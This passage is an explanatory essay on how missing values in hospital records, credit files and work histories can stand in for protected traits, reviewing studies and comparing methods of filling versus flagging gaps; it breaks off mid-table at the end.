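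### Clinical judgment as an input

The main argument for letting models use missing data is that it can reflect the same unrecorded judgment. When a doctor skips a test because the patient looks well, the missing result may be the only trace of that observation in the record. Labelling untested patients as healthy will also be right most of the time if doctors choose well whom to test.

Sim and colleagues cite a study in which breathing rates that staff recorded by hand predicted deterioration better than those from an automatic device. The study's researchers suggested that staff's concern about a patient affected the numbers they wrote down. Sim and colleagues also cite a randomized trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system that bases its predictions on how nurses record their observations. Hospital units that used it had fewer deaths, less sepsis and shorter stays. The trial is good evidence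 that a model can help patients by using recording patterns, but an average benefit doesn't show that every group gained equally.

Knowing whether a test was ordered can improve predictions more for one group than another, even when the labels are correct. Suppose 10% of patients in each group are ill. Doctors order a test for 10% of healthy patients in both groups, but for 80% of sick patients in group 1 and only 60% in group 2. With no information about individual patients, a model can only guess, so its AUC is 0.5 in both groups. Adding whether doctors ordered the test as an input raises the AUC to 0.85 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2. Removing this input would close the gap by making predictions worse for both groups.

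The strength of this argument depends on how much a model gains from using the gaps, and some models gain little. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) reports on models that predict bloodstream infections caused by central lines, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. Three ways of filling gaps performed similarly, with or without missingness indicators.

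In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026) tried to predict hospital admission for 707 patients from ten measurements related to long-term stress. The patients fell into 16 groups according to which measurements were missing, and one approach fitted a separate model to each group. This approach performed better than simpler methods on the patients used to train it, but not on new patients. Some groups were very small, including one with a single patient, so the models had probably fitted chance features of the patients in them.

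### Evidence about deployed models

None of these studies shows a deployed model using gaps as a proxy for race, sex or another protected trait. The matched emergency visits, the MIMIC-III order counts and the family-history records show that gaps or testing can differ between groups, though the lactate study found only small differences. The researchers who compared testing rates in emergency departments and intensive care didn't examine how a model used those differences. Agniel and colleagues and the Korean teams showed that ordering predicts outcomes, but they didn't test whether it helped a model because it reflected race or sex.

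Jeanselme and colleagues built research models from MIMIC-III and found that the method of handling missing data changed the differences in performance between groups. That doesn't show that missing data stood in for a trait. CONCERN comes closest to a deployed example, since hospitals used it and it relies on recording patterns, but the trial results that Sim and colleagues describe cover its benefits, not whether those patterns stood in for a protected trait.

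Hospitals don't know the true condition of patients they never tested. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* gives this as the reason it couldn't measure the effect of unequal testing on models. A model that predicts death is easier to check, because a hospital records a death on its wards whether or not anyone tested the patient. Deaths after discharge are less certain. The two hospitals that Agniel and colleagues studied identified most deaths by matching patients' details to a government list, and the researchers warn that matches can fail when details are missing or incorrect.

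## Credit files and job histories

Lenders and employers often use explicit rules for missing information. A credit scorecard can assign points to a blank field, and recruitment software can reject anyone whose work history has a gap. These rules are easier to inspect than a trained model's response to a missing blood test, but it can be just as hard to tell what the missing information means.

### Points for a missing answer

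A scorecard divides each feature into ranges or categories, called bins, and gives each bin a number of points. An applicant's score is the sum of the points for the bins they fall into. *Credit Scorecard Modeling with Missing Values*, a tutorial from MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, builds a scorecard from the records of 1,200 customers, of whom 803 repaid ("good") and 397 didn't ("bad"). Some customers have no recorded age or residential status, so each of those features gets an extra bin for missing values.

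For each bin, the software compares the odds of repayment with the odds among all customers:

weight of evidence = ln(odds in the bin / odds overall)

A logistic regression then decides how much each feature should count, and the software converts the results into points. In this example, a score of 500 means odds of 2 to 1 that the customer will repay, and every extra 50 points doubles the odds. The documentation for Toad, another scorecard program, gives the general formula, which here works out as score = 450 + 72.1 × ln(odds). These are some of the bins:

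| Bin | Good | Bad | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 33 | 69 | 52 | −0.42 | 54 |
| Age 58 or over | 93 | 25 | 0.61 | 97 |
| Age missing | 19 | 11 | −0.16 | 65 |
| Tenant | 296 | 161 | −0.10 | 62 |
| Home owner | 352 | 171 | 0.02 | 73 |
| Residential status missing | 27 | 13 | 0.03 | 74 |
| Employed | 407 | 158 | 0.24 | 87 |
| Employment status "Unknown" | 396 | 239 | −0.20 | 59 |

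A customer whose age is missing gets 32 points fewer than an otherwise identical customer aged 58 or over, which cuts the predicted odds of repayment by about a third. But the same customer gets 11 points more than someone under 33. The bin for missing values works like a missingness indicator in a linear model and can raise or lower the score. A customer with no residential status gets slightly more points than a home owner.

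The 65 points for a missing age are based on data from only 30 people. Eleven of them (37%) failed to repay, compared with 33% of all customers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The most important entry is "unknown" employment status. The software treats it as an ordinary category, not as missing data, so an analyst who looked for gaps by counting blank cells would find none in this column. More than half of the customers are in this category, and they get 28 points fewer than employed customers. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had an unknown status, this category alone would lower the first group's average score by 5.6 points relative to the second's.

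The software needs a different rule when a value is missing for a new applicant but was never missing in the training data. By default, it returns no score. The analyst can instead have it give the applicant the lowest points available for that feature. One applicant in the tutorial has no recorded income and gets 29 points for it, the same as someone earning less than 29,000, for a total of 451. With a recorded income of 48,000, the total would be 519 and the predicted odds of repayment would be 2.6 times as high. A lender might choose this rule so that nobody gains by leaving out a low income. But the penalty comes from a software setting, because the training data contain no evidence about people with missing incomes.

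### Who has no credit score

Many lenders rely on a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments. Some people have no record at a bureau, and others have one with too little recent information to score.

The standard estimate comes from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which reported in its *Data Point* (2015) that 26 million adults had no credit record in 2010 and another 19 million had a record but no score. According to American Banker's summary of the findings, *CFPB Uncovers Problems in Credit Reporting* (2015), almost 30% of adults in low-income neighbourhoods had no record and another 15% had one that couldn't be scored, compared with 4% and 5% in higher-income neighbourhoods.

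The differences by race were smaller. About 15% of Black and Hispanic adults had no credit record, compared with 9% of White adults. Another 13% of Black adults and 12% of Hispanic adults had a credit record but no score, compared with 7% of White adults. According to the CFPB (2015), these differences appear early in adult life and persist.

Ten years later, the CFPB (2025) reported that the original data had left out everyone whose only entries were deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the first report had counted these people as having no record. A smaller error was that it had counted people as having a record when their files showed only that a lender had looked them up.

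| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record with no recent activity, no score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record with too little information, no score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction roughly halved the number of people with no record, from 25.9 million to 13.5 million, but hardly changed the total number with no score. It mostly moved people from having no record to having a record but no score. A lender that looks only at the score sees the same blank for both groups, but the difference matters to a lender with separate bins for "no record" and "no score", because someone with an old debt in collection may not present the same risk as someone who has never borrowed.

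The CFPB has not revised the figures by race and neighbourhood, so they still rest on the faulty data. The combined share of adults without a score is probably the more reliable comparison, because the revision barely changed the national total. In 2010, 28% of Black adults and 16% of White adults had no score.

A missing credit score is a weak clue to a person's race and a stronger clue to whether they live in a low-income neighbourhood. At these rates, a missing score would explain about 2% of the variation in race in a population with equal numbers of Black and White adults. It would explain about 16% of the variation in neighbourhood type in a population split equally between low-income and higher-income neighbourhoods.

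### Scores that predict poorly

Many people's credit scores are poor predictors of whether they will repay. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this using the credit records of about 50 million Americans from the credit bureau TransUnion. They compared mortgage applicants' scores at the time they applied with whether they defaulted in the next two years.

Lenders don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson counted defaults on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. More than 90% of rejected applicants had at least one such debt. The substitute is imperfect, because only 35% of approved borrowers who fell behind on their mortgage had also fallen 90 days behind on another debt.

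The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes and 0.868 for everyone else. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses. When they compared these inferences with what a sample of borrowers had reported about themselves, at least a quarter of the minority borrowers were in the wrong group. These errors probably make the measured gap between minority applicants and others too small.

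The gap could come from the scoring model or from the records it uses. A model might fit the majority better because it trains mostly on them, or because the law stops it from treating groups differently. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. In one test they fitted a separate model to each group, and in another they gave both groups equal weight in training. The table shows AUCs for the commercial score and for XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree program, using 219 features of the credit file.

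| | Minority | Others | Gap | Low income | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial score | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.055 | 0.744 | 0.830 | 0.086 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.840 | 0.887 | 0.047 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.077 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.839 | 0.887 | 0.048 | 0.814 | 0.888 | 0.074 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.046 | 0.812 | 0.888 | 0.076 |

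XGBoost predicted better than the commercial score for every group, but most of the gap remained, and neither change to the training made much difference. The researchers conclude that the problem lies mainly in the records.

They then sorted the records into nine types by how full each one was, whether it included a mortgage and whether it showed past defaults. They counted a file as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. Minority applicants more often had the types of file for which scores predict poorly, and this accounted for 46% of their gap. For low-income applicants the figure was 53%.

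People often summarise this result as a problem of thin files, but the details point elsewhere. Here are three of the nine types:

| Type of file | AUC, minority | AUC, others | Share of minority applicants | Share of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, no past default | 0.752 | 0.827 | 14% | 15% |
| Thin, serious past default | 0.665 | 0.688 | 24% | 11% |
| Full, with a mortgage and no past default | 0.792 | 0.820 | 11% | 25% |

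Minority applicants were more than twice as likely as others to have a thin file with a serious default, but no more likely to have a thin file without defaults. In a repeat of the calculation using the published figures, sorting files only by whether they are thin accounts for about 7% of the gap between minority applicants and others, while sorting them only by past default accounts for about a third.

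This may understate the effect of very sparse files, because the study defines "thin" broadly. The score's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The study also included only people who had a score, so it can't show what happens to those with no record.

The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report some groups' first defaults less reliably, or that first defaults are harder to predict for people with less stable incomes.

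In the same study, XGBoost predicted minority status from credit data with an AUC of 0.727 and low income with an AUC of 0.853. By the method used for vital signs, a model that used the credit file purely as a stand-in for minority status would reproduce roughly a tenth of any difference in risk. It is unknown how much of this comes from missing values. Missing values do affect predictions of default, because one of the more influential features in the group-specific models recorded only whether "months since most recent charge-off" had a missing-value code. A charge-off is a debt that a lender has given up on collecting, so the number is missing for someone who has never had one, and in that case the gap is a good sign.

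### Two ways a gap can cost someone a loan

A "missing" bin with a low score reduces an applicant's total because the model counts missing data as a sign of risk. A sparse file can also lead a lender to deny someone a loan, even when the average score of similar applicants is no lower, because the lender can't tell good borrowers from bad ones.

Suppose half of a group's members have a 2% chance of default and half have a 14% chance, so the average is 8%. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is 5% or less. If the credit file places people in the correct half 90% of the time, those who look safe have an average risk of 3.2%, and the lender approves them. If it is correct only 60% of the time, those who look safe have an average risk of 6.8%, and the lender rejects everyone, including the people whose true risk is 2%, even though the estimates are correct on average in both cases.

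Poor information can also help an applicant. If the lender accepted risks of up to 10%, the less accurate file would lead it to approve the whole group, including people with a 14% risk.

A lender can remove the first problem by changing the points it assigns to a missing value, but this does nothing about the second. Imputation does not help with the second either, because an estimate based on the rest of the file adds no new facts about the applicant.

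Blattner and Nelson built a mathematical model of mortgage lending to estimate the cost of imprecision. With a credit score as the only information, the lender's best estimate of an applicant's risk is:

estimate = (h × score + h₀ × group average) / (h + h₀)

Here h is the precision of the score and h₀ reflects how similar the group's members are to each other. The less precise the score, the closer the estimate is to the group average. The model assumes that lenders know how precise each applicant's score is, or equivalently which group the applicant belongs to. A lender that inferred the group from how sparse the file was, then applied that group's average, would be using gaps as a proxy for group membership. A lender could instead use the average for everyone with a similar file, but that average would still partly reflect which groups have such files.

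In the model, minority applicants' approval rate rose from 37.4% to 45.4% when their scores were made as precise as other applicants' scores. This closed almost half of the gap with other applicants, whose rate was 54.5%. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also exposed risky loans that lenders had been approving. These results are simulated and assume that competition leaves lenders with no profit.

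Blattner and Nelson also describe a feedback loop like the one in hospital testing. A person who is refused credit has fewer chances to build a history, which makes the next score less precise.

### Rent, bank accounts and other new data

Adding information is the obvious remedy for an uninformative credit file. When Blattner and Nelson reduced their lending model's inputs to the credit score alone, the rate of mistaken rejections rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants. It rose by less than one point for other applicants. Information from outside the credit file therefore seems to matter most for people whose files are least informative.

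However, the kind of information matters. When the researchers added records of payday loans, small, expensive loans that many mainstream bureaus don't track, the gap in accuracy between groups did not shrink. They cite earlier research that found people who used payday loans tended to be behind on their ordinary debts too, so the new records may have repeated information in the old ones.

Bank account data look more promising. *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), a study of six lenders by the American research organisation FinRegLab, found that measures of money coming in and out generally predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores. Lenders can also use bank account data to see whether someone pays rent on time. Since 2021, the mortgage company Fannie Mae has counted regular rent payments in an applicant's favour, without counting missed payments or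 a lack of rent records against them.

Each new data source adds a column with its own gaps. Someone without a bank account has no cash-flow data. According to official surveys cited in the CFPB's correction, the share of American households without an account fell from 8.2% in 2011 to 5.4% in 2019. These households were much less likely to have a credit card or a personal loan, so the new data are often missing for the same people as the old. Rent records are missing for people who pay in cash, live with relatives or own their homes, so a single "no rent record" bin would combine people in very different circumstances.

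Even a rule that never deducts points for missing data can leave some people worse off. If most applicants gain 20 points for paying rent and the lender raises its cut-off to keep its losses steady, applicants without rent records are less likely to be approved. They may still be better off than under a rule like the tutorial's, which gives a missing value the fewest points possible.

### Gaps in a work history

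A gap in employment on a CV may mean that someone was caring for a child, ill, in prison or looking for work. Which protected trait the gap suggests, if any, depends on the reason. Someone who took time off to care for a child is more likely to be a woman. Soparkar, writing for the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, reports that a quarter of American mothers and 7% of American fathers with children under 18 stay at home. If gaps on CVs followed the same pattern, and there were equal numbers of mothers and fathers, 78% of the parents with a gap would be women. The gap would explain about 6% of the variation in sex, which is three times the share of the variation in race that a missing credit score explains.

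To measure how employers respond to different work histories, researchers send them invented CVs that are otherwise identical. Weisshaar (2018) sent applications to 3,374 job openings in 50 American cities. All the applicants were parents in professional occupations. Some were employed, and others had been out of work for 18 months after being laid off or leaving to look after their children. The table shows how many got a callback, meaning an invitation to interview or a request for more information.

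| | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Laid off | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| At home with children | 4.9% | 5.4% |

The laid-off and stay-at-home applicants had gaps of the same length, but the laid-off applicants got almost twice as many callbacks. Employers were therefore responding to the reason for the gap as well as the gap itself. In a separate survey, people rated both groups as less capable than applicants with jobs, but rated the stay-at-home parents as less reliable and much less committed than the laid-off applicants.

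Employers treated mothers and fathers with the same history much alike, but the penalty affects more mothers because more of them have that history. Suppose a quarter of the mothers and 7% of the fathers in an applicant pool have been at home with children, and the rest are employed. At Weisshaar's rates, 12.7% of the mothers and 14.0% of the fathers would get callbacks, even though employed mothers do slightly better than employed fathers.

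The national averages also hide some differences between mothers and fathers with the same employment status. In cities where many people competed for each job, Weisshaar's analysis predicted a callback rate of 15.7% for employed fathers and 7.9% for employed mothers.

A British experiment found a much smaller penalty. For *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, Kristal, Nicks and colleagues sent 9,022 applications from invented mothers. One version of the CV showed a current job. Two others showed a gap of two and a half years, either unexplained or with a note that the applicant had left to look after her children. The last version hid the gap by replacing the dates of each job with its length, such as "5 years".

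The CVs without dates had the highest callback rate, 2.9 percentage points above CVs with a current job, 4.9 above those with an unexplained gap and 5.0 above those with an explained one. CVs with a visible gap therefore had a callback rate only about 2 points lower than those with a current job, a difference of about one and a half standard errors that could be chance. Explaining the gap made almost no difference, although career advisers often recommend it.

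The new format also did better than a CV with no gap, so hiding the gap can't be the whole reason for the improvement. In follow-up online experiments, Kristal and colleagues found that listing the length of each job helped readers notice experience. When the true total was 10 years, readers of the new format remembered an average of 9.4 years, and readers of the standard format remembered 8.4. The new format helped men as well as women. It might not help with software that calculates work history from dates, because it leaves the dates out.

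Other experiments disagree about the size of the penalty. CSU Channel Islands (2022) describes a study by the economist Tomlin in which new mothers with a break from their field were about half as likely to get a reply as those who had kept working, whether they explained the break, left it unexplained or had spent it working in childcare. *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* found no link between the length of unemployment and callbacks for college-educated women applying for administrative jobs in the United States. Filling the gap with a low-level job reduced their chances of a callback.

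The penalty seems to depend on the job, the country and the reason for the gap. These experiments were about parents and people who had lost jobs, so they can't show how employers treat someone returning from illness or prison.

### Software that reads CVs

Unlike a human reader, a simple CV filter can't take the reason for a gap into account. In a 2021 interview with the Harvard Gazette, the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller said that half of American companies had a filter to exclude applicants who had been out of work for the last six months or had a longer gap in their history. WorkingNation quotes him putting the figure at almost 50% and explaining that such filters combine to remove nearly qualified applicants before any human assesses them.

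Fuller was describing research for *Hidden Workers*, a report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues on people whom hiring systems overlook. The report lists caregivers, veterans, former prisoners and people with disabilities among the groups that companies systematically exclude. The share of companies that use a filter doesn't show how many applicants the filter rejects, or how many of those a human recruiter would have rejected anyway.

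A filter is harsher than the employers in Weisshaar's experiment, who still called back about one in twenty stay-at-home parents. It also differs from a model that learns from data, because a person set the six-month limit, just as a person set the rule that gives a missing income the lowest points. The limit can stay in place even if people with gaps turn out to be good employees.

Language models can read the explanation for a gap, so they might avoid this bluntness, or they might reproduce the prejudices that Weisshaar found in people. The early evidence is incomplete. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude and Llama to match CVs to job categories and to summarise them. They varied signs of race, sex, parental leave, pregnancy and political affiliation. The results were stable across race and sex,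 but some models' results changed with pregnancy and political affiliation.

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank a CV against a copy with added achievements related to disability, such as a scholarship and a leadership award. GPT-4 tended to rank the version without them higher, although the additions should have made the applicant stronger. Written instructions about fairness to disabled people reduced the bias.

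The second experiment tested responses to information on the CV, so it is evidence of prejudice about disability, not about gaps. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Researchers could test a current model directly by giving it the four versions of the CV that Kristal and colleagues sent to employers. Comparing its responses to explained and unexplained gaps would show whether it responds to the missing years or to the reason for them.

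## Filling gaps or flagging them

An organisation that trains a model on incomplete records has to decide whether to include indicators showing which values are missing. It can fill the blanks and leave out the indicators to try to remove a proxy. In the invented hospital with unequal rates of illness, a missing test helped predict illness only because patients without one were more likely to belong to group 2. Leaving out the indicators removes that proxy, and the model gives every patient the same score of 20%.

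Flagging blanks can preserve information that is nowhere else in the record, such as a doctor's judgment that a patient looked well enough to skip a test. A model without this information makes worse predictions, and accuracy may fall most for the group with the most blanks. Most experiments comparing filling with flagging measure a model's errors in different groups but don't check whether the model uses gaps as a stand-in for a trait, so a method can do well in them even if the model does this.

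### Filling with a group's own average

Jeanselme and colleagues proved that filling each blank with the average for the person's own group can be less accurate than using the average for everyone, even for the group that the analyst wants to protect. Analysts who worry about differences between groups often use group averages because they expect them to be more accurate.

Let α be the share of a group's values that are on record, and σ the standard deviation of all the group's values. Let ρ be the correlation, within the group, between a value and whether it is on record. A positive ρ means that staff record high values more often than low ones. Then:

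average missing value − average recorded value = −ρσ / √(α(1 − α))

This is the bias from filling gaps with the group average, and a negative result means the fill is too high. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance between a value and whether it is recorded is ρσ√(α(1 − α)). Dividing this by α(1 − α) gives the difference between the averages of the recorded and missing values.

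Suppose doctors weigh half of a group's patients (α = 0.5), mostly those who look heavy (ρ = 0.4), and σ is 10 kg. The bias is −0.4 × 10 / 0.5 = −8 kg, so if the group's recorded weights average 86 kg, its missing weights average 78 kg. Filling the gaps with the group's recorded average would make the filled-in weights 8 kg too high on average. If the recorded weights in the whole population average 80 kg, filling the gaps with that average would make them only 2 kg too high.

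The mean squared error is the square of this bias plus the variance of the missing weights, and no single fill value can reduce that variance. If the missing weights are as spread out as the recorded ones, the variance is 84, so the mean squared error is 148 with the group average and 88 with the population average.

The result depends on ρ:

| ρ | Average missing weight | Group average (86 kg) | Population average (80 kg) |
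|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 78 kg | 8 kg too high | 2 kg too high |
| 0 | 86 kg | Correct | 6 kg too low |
| −0.4 | 94 kg | 8 kg too low | 14 kg too low |

In this example, the population average is the better fill whenever ρ is above 0.15. An analyst can calculate α and both recorded averages, but ρ depends on the missing weights. The recorded weights are compatible with every row of the table, so the analyst can't tell from the data which fill is better.

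Jeanselme and colleagues also proved that filling missing values with group averages can widen the difference in filling error between groups. In their example, changing only the unknown correlations in the two groups reverses which method gives the smaller difference, even though the recorded averages, group sizes and rates of missing values stay the same.

### Simulations with known causes

Accurate predictions matter more than accurate fills, so Jeanselme and colleagues also simulated 101,000 patients, including 1,000 from a minority group. Two-thirds of each group were ill. The illness raised one measurement in the majority and a different one in the minority, and only the measurement that revealed illness in the minority had gaps.

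The researchers created these gaps to match their three accounts of unequal care. Under limited access, half of the minority's values were missing and none of the majority's were. Under a guideline, whether a value was missing depended on the other measurement, and under selective testing it depended on the missing value itself. The table shows a logistic regression's AUC among minority patients. MICE is a standard method that predicts each missing value from the other features and draws several plausible versions.

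| Cause of gaps | Population average | Group average | MICE | MICE using group | MICE using group, plus indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 0.679 | 0.872 | 0.651 | 0.795 | 0.694 |
| Guideline | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.815 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Selective testing | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.630 | 0.774 |

No method was best for every cause of missing data. Filling gaps with group averages gave the minority the highest AUC under limited access and the lowest under the guideline. An analyst who checked only the AUC for all patients would have missed this. Under limited access, that AUC was 0.995 or 0.996 with every method, because the minority made up only 1% of patients.

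Indicators helped a great deal under selective testing, where a gap gave information about the missing value. Under limited access, only minority patients had gaps, so a gap identified a patient as a member of the minority but was unrelated to illness within that group. In this setting, adding indicators to the version of MICE that uses group lowered the minority's AUC by 0.10. But adding them raised it from 0.679 to 0.725 with population averages, and from 0.651 to 0.684 with the version of MICE that ignores group. A logistic regression must also fit both groups with one set of weights, so a more flexible model might have served the minority better throughout.

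### Intensive care records

The same researchers then tried these methods on MIMIC-III, the intensive care records in which the average patient lacks about 26 of 67 laboratory tests. They used only the test results to predict which of 36,296 adults would die in the week after their first day. The AUC was about 0.74 with each method of filling the gaps, and rose to about 0.79 when they added indicators to MICE.

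They also reported results by group. The results below are for gaps filled with population averages, with and without indicators for missing data. The false negative rate assumes that the hospital gives extra attention to the 30% of patients with the highest scores.

| Patients | AUC without indicators | AUC with | False negative rate without | False negative rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.807 | 0.827 | 27.1% | 22.4% |
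| Not Black | 0.742 | 0.786 | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Women | 0.736 | 0.770 | 34.8% | 29.5% |
| Men | 0.753 | 0.801 | 36.7% | 29.6% |
| Publicly insured | 0.735 | 0.773 | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Privately insured | 0.753 | 0.816 | 43.7% | 30.2% |

Missingness indicators improved both measures for all six groups. Each AUC compares patients only with others in the same group, so the indicators can't have raised it merely by revealing group membership. They must have held other information about who would die. This is good evidence for keeping them, although the model could also have used them as a proxy for group membership.

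Indicators made the model less fair when measured by AUC but fairer when measured by false negative rate. The AUC gap between men and women grew from 0.017 to 0.031, and the gap between privately and publicly insured patients grew from 0.018 to 0.043. The gap in false negative rates fell from 10.1 percentage points to 1.2 between the two insurance groups and almost disappeared between men and women.

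For some groups, the choice of fill had a larger effect than the indicators did. Filling missing values with group averages instead of population averages raised the false negative rate for Black patients from 27.1% to 45.8%, while the rate for other patients fell slightly to 35.0%. The model's overall AUC changed by no more than 0.001. Based on the published standard errors, only an estimated 40 or so Black patients in the test set died, so the increase amounts to seven or eight people. The false negative rate also rose for privately insured patients, a larger group, from 43.7% to 59.6%.

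A likely explanation is that the group averages encoded the trait. The model had no column for race, but every blank now held a number that depended on race. A linear model adds these numbers up, so a whole group's scores rise or fall roughly together. Such a shift changes how many patients fall below the cut-off but hardly affects the AUC within the group. Consistent with this, the AUC moved only from 0.807 to 0.802 among Black patients and from 0.753 to 0.755 among privately insured patients. An analyst who fills gaps by group to protect that group may therefore reintroduce a trait that someone else deliberately removed.

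### When a fill destroys information

*Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* gives the main theoretical argument against filling. It considers the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach while keeping the difference in error rates between groups (equalized odds) within a set limit. For any share a below one-third, there is a dataset in which filling the gaps lowers this best accuracy by at least a:

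best accuracy after filling ≤ best accuracy with gaps left in − a

The proof uses a single yes/no question. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people leave it blank, and all of them are true cases. The other 800 split evenly between "yes" and "no", and none is a case. A classifier that selects everyone who left it blank is right every time, in both groups.

Filling the blanks with "yes" leaves 600 people with a "yes", of whom 200 are cases. Selecting them all produces 400 mistakes, and selecting nobody produces 200, so the best accuracy is 80%. More data or a better model can't improve on this, and filling the blanks with "no" gives the same result. The limit is one-third because beyond that point cases would outnumber non-cases among those with a "yes".

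The fairness limit doesn't cause the loss, because the best possible accuracy would be 80% even without it. Selecting nobody satisfies equalized odds only because it misses every true case in both groups. The theorem therefore supports the claim that filling can waste information, but it doesn't show that filling treats one group worse than another.

It is also consistent with the proof by Le Morvan and colleagues that a flexible model can tell from filled data which values were missing, because their proof assumes continuous features. If the example used a lactate test with unrounded results instead of a yes/no question, a decision tree could still pick out the 200 blanks after the analyst filled them with the average.

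When measurements are rounded, the fill value still identifies untested patients, but with some errors. If the laboratory reports lactate to one decimal place, missing results are filled with 1.8, and 40 of the 800 tested patients really have a lactate of 1.8, then classifying everyone at 1.8 as untested produces 40 mistakes and an accuracy of 96%.

The theorem also assumes that the fill is a value the feature can take. If the analyst codes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1 and fills the blanks with the average, say 0.5, a decision tree can still tell which values were missing. An organisation that wants to hide the gaps in a yes/no column would therefore need to fill them with 0s or 1s, though another column may still reveal them.

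### Fair classifiers that keep the mask

Fairness interventions are algorithms that train or adjust a classifier so that its results differ less between groups. Most of them require complete data, which is why analysts usually fill the gaps first. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* proposes ways to prepare the data so that these algorithms also receive the mask. Three of them are for linear classifiers:

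- Missingness indicators, with zeros in place of the missing values.
- Products of indicators and features, which let the weight on one feature change when another is missing.
- Clustering, which sorts records by which values are missing and trains a separate fair classifier for each cluster. It splits a cluster only if separate models predict better and both parts contain enough people from each group.

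Clustering is useful when a missing value reverses what another feature predicts. The researchers built an artificial dataset in which low values of one feature indicated a true case if a second feature was present, and high values did if it was missing. An indicator can't represent this because it only adds a constant to the score. Clustering gave nearly perfect accuracy with very little difference between groups. With one of the interventions, a classifier trained on filled data could match that fairness only by being no more accurate than a random guess.

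For other types of model, the paper proposes FairMissBag, which draws many samples from the training records, keeping the proportions of each group and label the same. It then adds indicators, fills the gaps in each sample separately and trains a fair classifier on each one. To make a prediction, it picks a classifier at random or averages their scores. If every classifier keeps the difference in error rates within the limit, picking one at random does too, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest difference.

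The experiments support flagging, but less strongly than the paper's claim of consistent improvement suggests. In COMPAS and a reconstructed version of Adult, the researchers created the gaps themselves. When data were MCAR or MAR, flagging did about as well as filling. When data were MNAR, models with indicators and products were clearly more accurate. But to create the MNAR gaps in COMPAS, the researchers deleted the number of previous convictions for 40% of defendants who went on to reoffend and 10% of those who didn't. If half of all defendants reoffend, a blank then means an 80% chance of reoffending. Few real gaps are likely to predict an event up to two years away so strongly.

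The US school survey is a better test because its gaps are real. The task was to predict math scores. With one fairness intervention, all three linear methods did better than filling. With another, indicators helped only slightly, and products raised accuracy but also increased the difference between groups. Indicators also improved results for three of four further interventions.

As an alternative, Jeong, Wang and Calmon propose a fair decision tree that doesn't need missing values filled in, because it learns which branch to send them down at each question. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* notes that finding this tree requires solving a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem that can take a lot of computing.

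All these methods aim for similar results across groups, but none of them stops a model from using the mask as a proxy. They might even encourage it, because a classifier that doesn't receive the trait can adjust its error rates by group more easily if it can infer each person's group, and the mask may help it do so.

### Deleting incomplete records

Analysts can also delete every training record that has a gap instead of filling it. In experiments on Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data, Bhatti and colleagues found that deletion gave the smallest differences between groups on average, while filling with the most common value or with values from similar records gave the largest. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) tended to be the fairest classifiers and logistic regression the least fair. Fairer combinations of method and classifier were less accurate in the German data,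 but there was no clear trade-off in the other two datasets.

This is a surprising result for a method that throws data away, especially as the researchers set the rate of missingness at 50%. But it applies to a narrow situation. They created gaps in only one or two features of each dataset, whereas deleting incomplete records from MIMIC-III would leave almost nobody. Their test records were complete, but a bank can't delete an applicant who has no credit score. They didn't try indicators, so we can't tell from their results whether deleting incomplete records is better than flagging the gaps.

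### Models that avoid missing values

A model can also learn to make predictions without needing the values that are missing. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, call a model's dependence on such values its missingness reliance. This is the share of people for whom the model has to use at least one missing value, or whatever fills its place. Training then minimises:

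prediction error + penalty × missingness reliance

In a decision tree, the penalty applies each time the tree splits on a feature that is missing for some of the people who reach that split. A linear model uses the same features for everyone, so it can only give less weight to features that are often missing.

Their example is a model that diagnoses cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree starts with the result of a brain scan, which 77% of patients don't have, and its AUC is 0.74. The alternative starts with a short cognitive test and uses the scan only if the patient did badly. Its AUC is 0.73, and it never needs a value that is missing. This works because doctors order scans for patients with poor test results, so the tree uses information in the same order as the doctors gathered it.

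The table compares XGBoost with gradient-boosted trees trained to avoid missing values.

| Prediction | XGBoost: AUC | XGBoost: reliance | Avoiding trees: AUC | Avoiding trees: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
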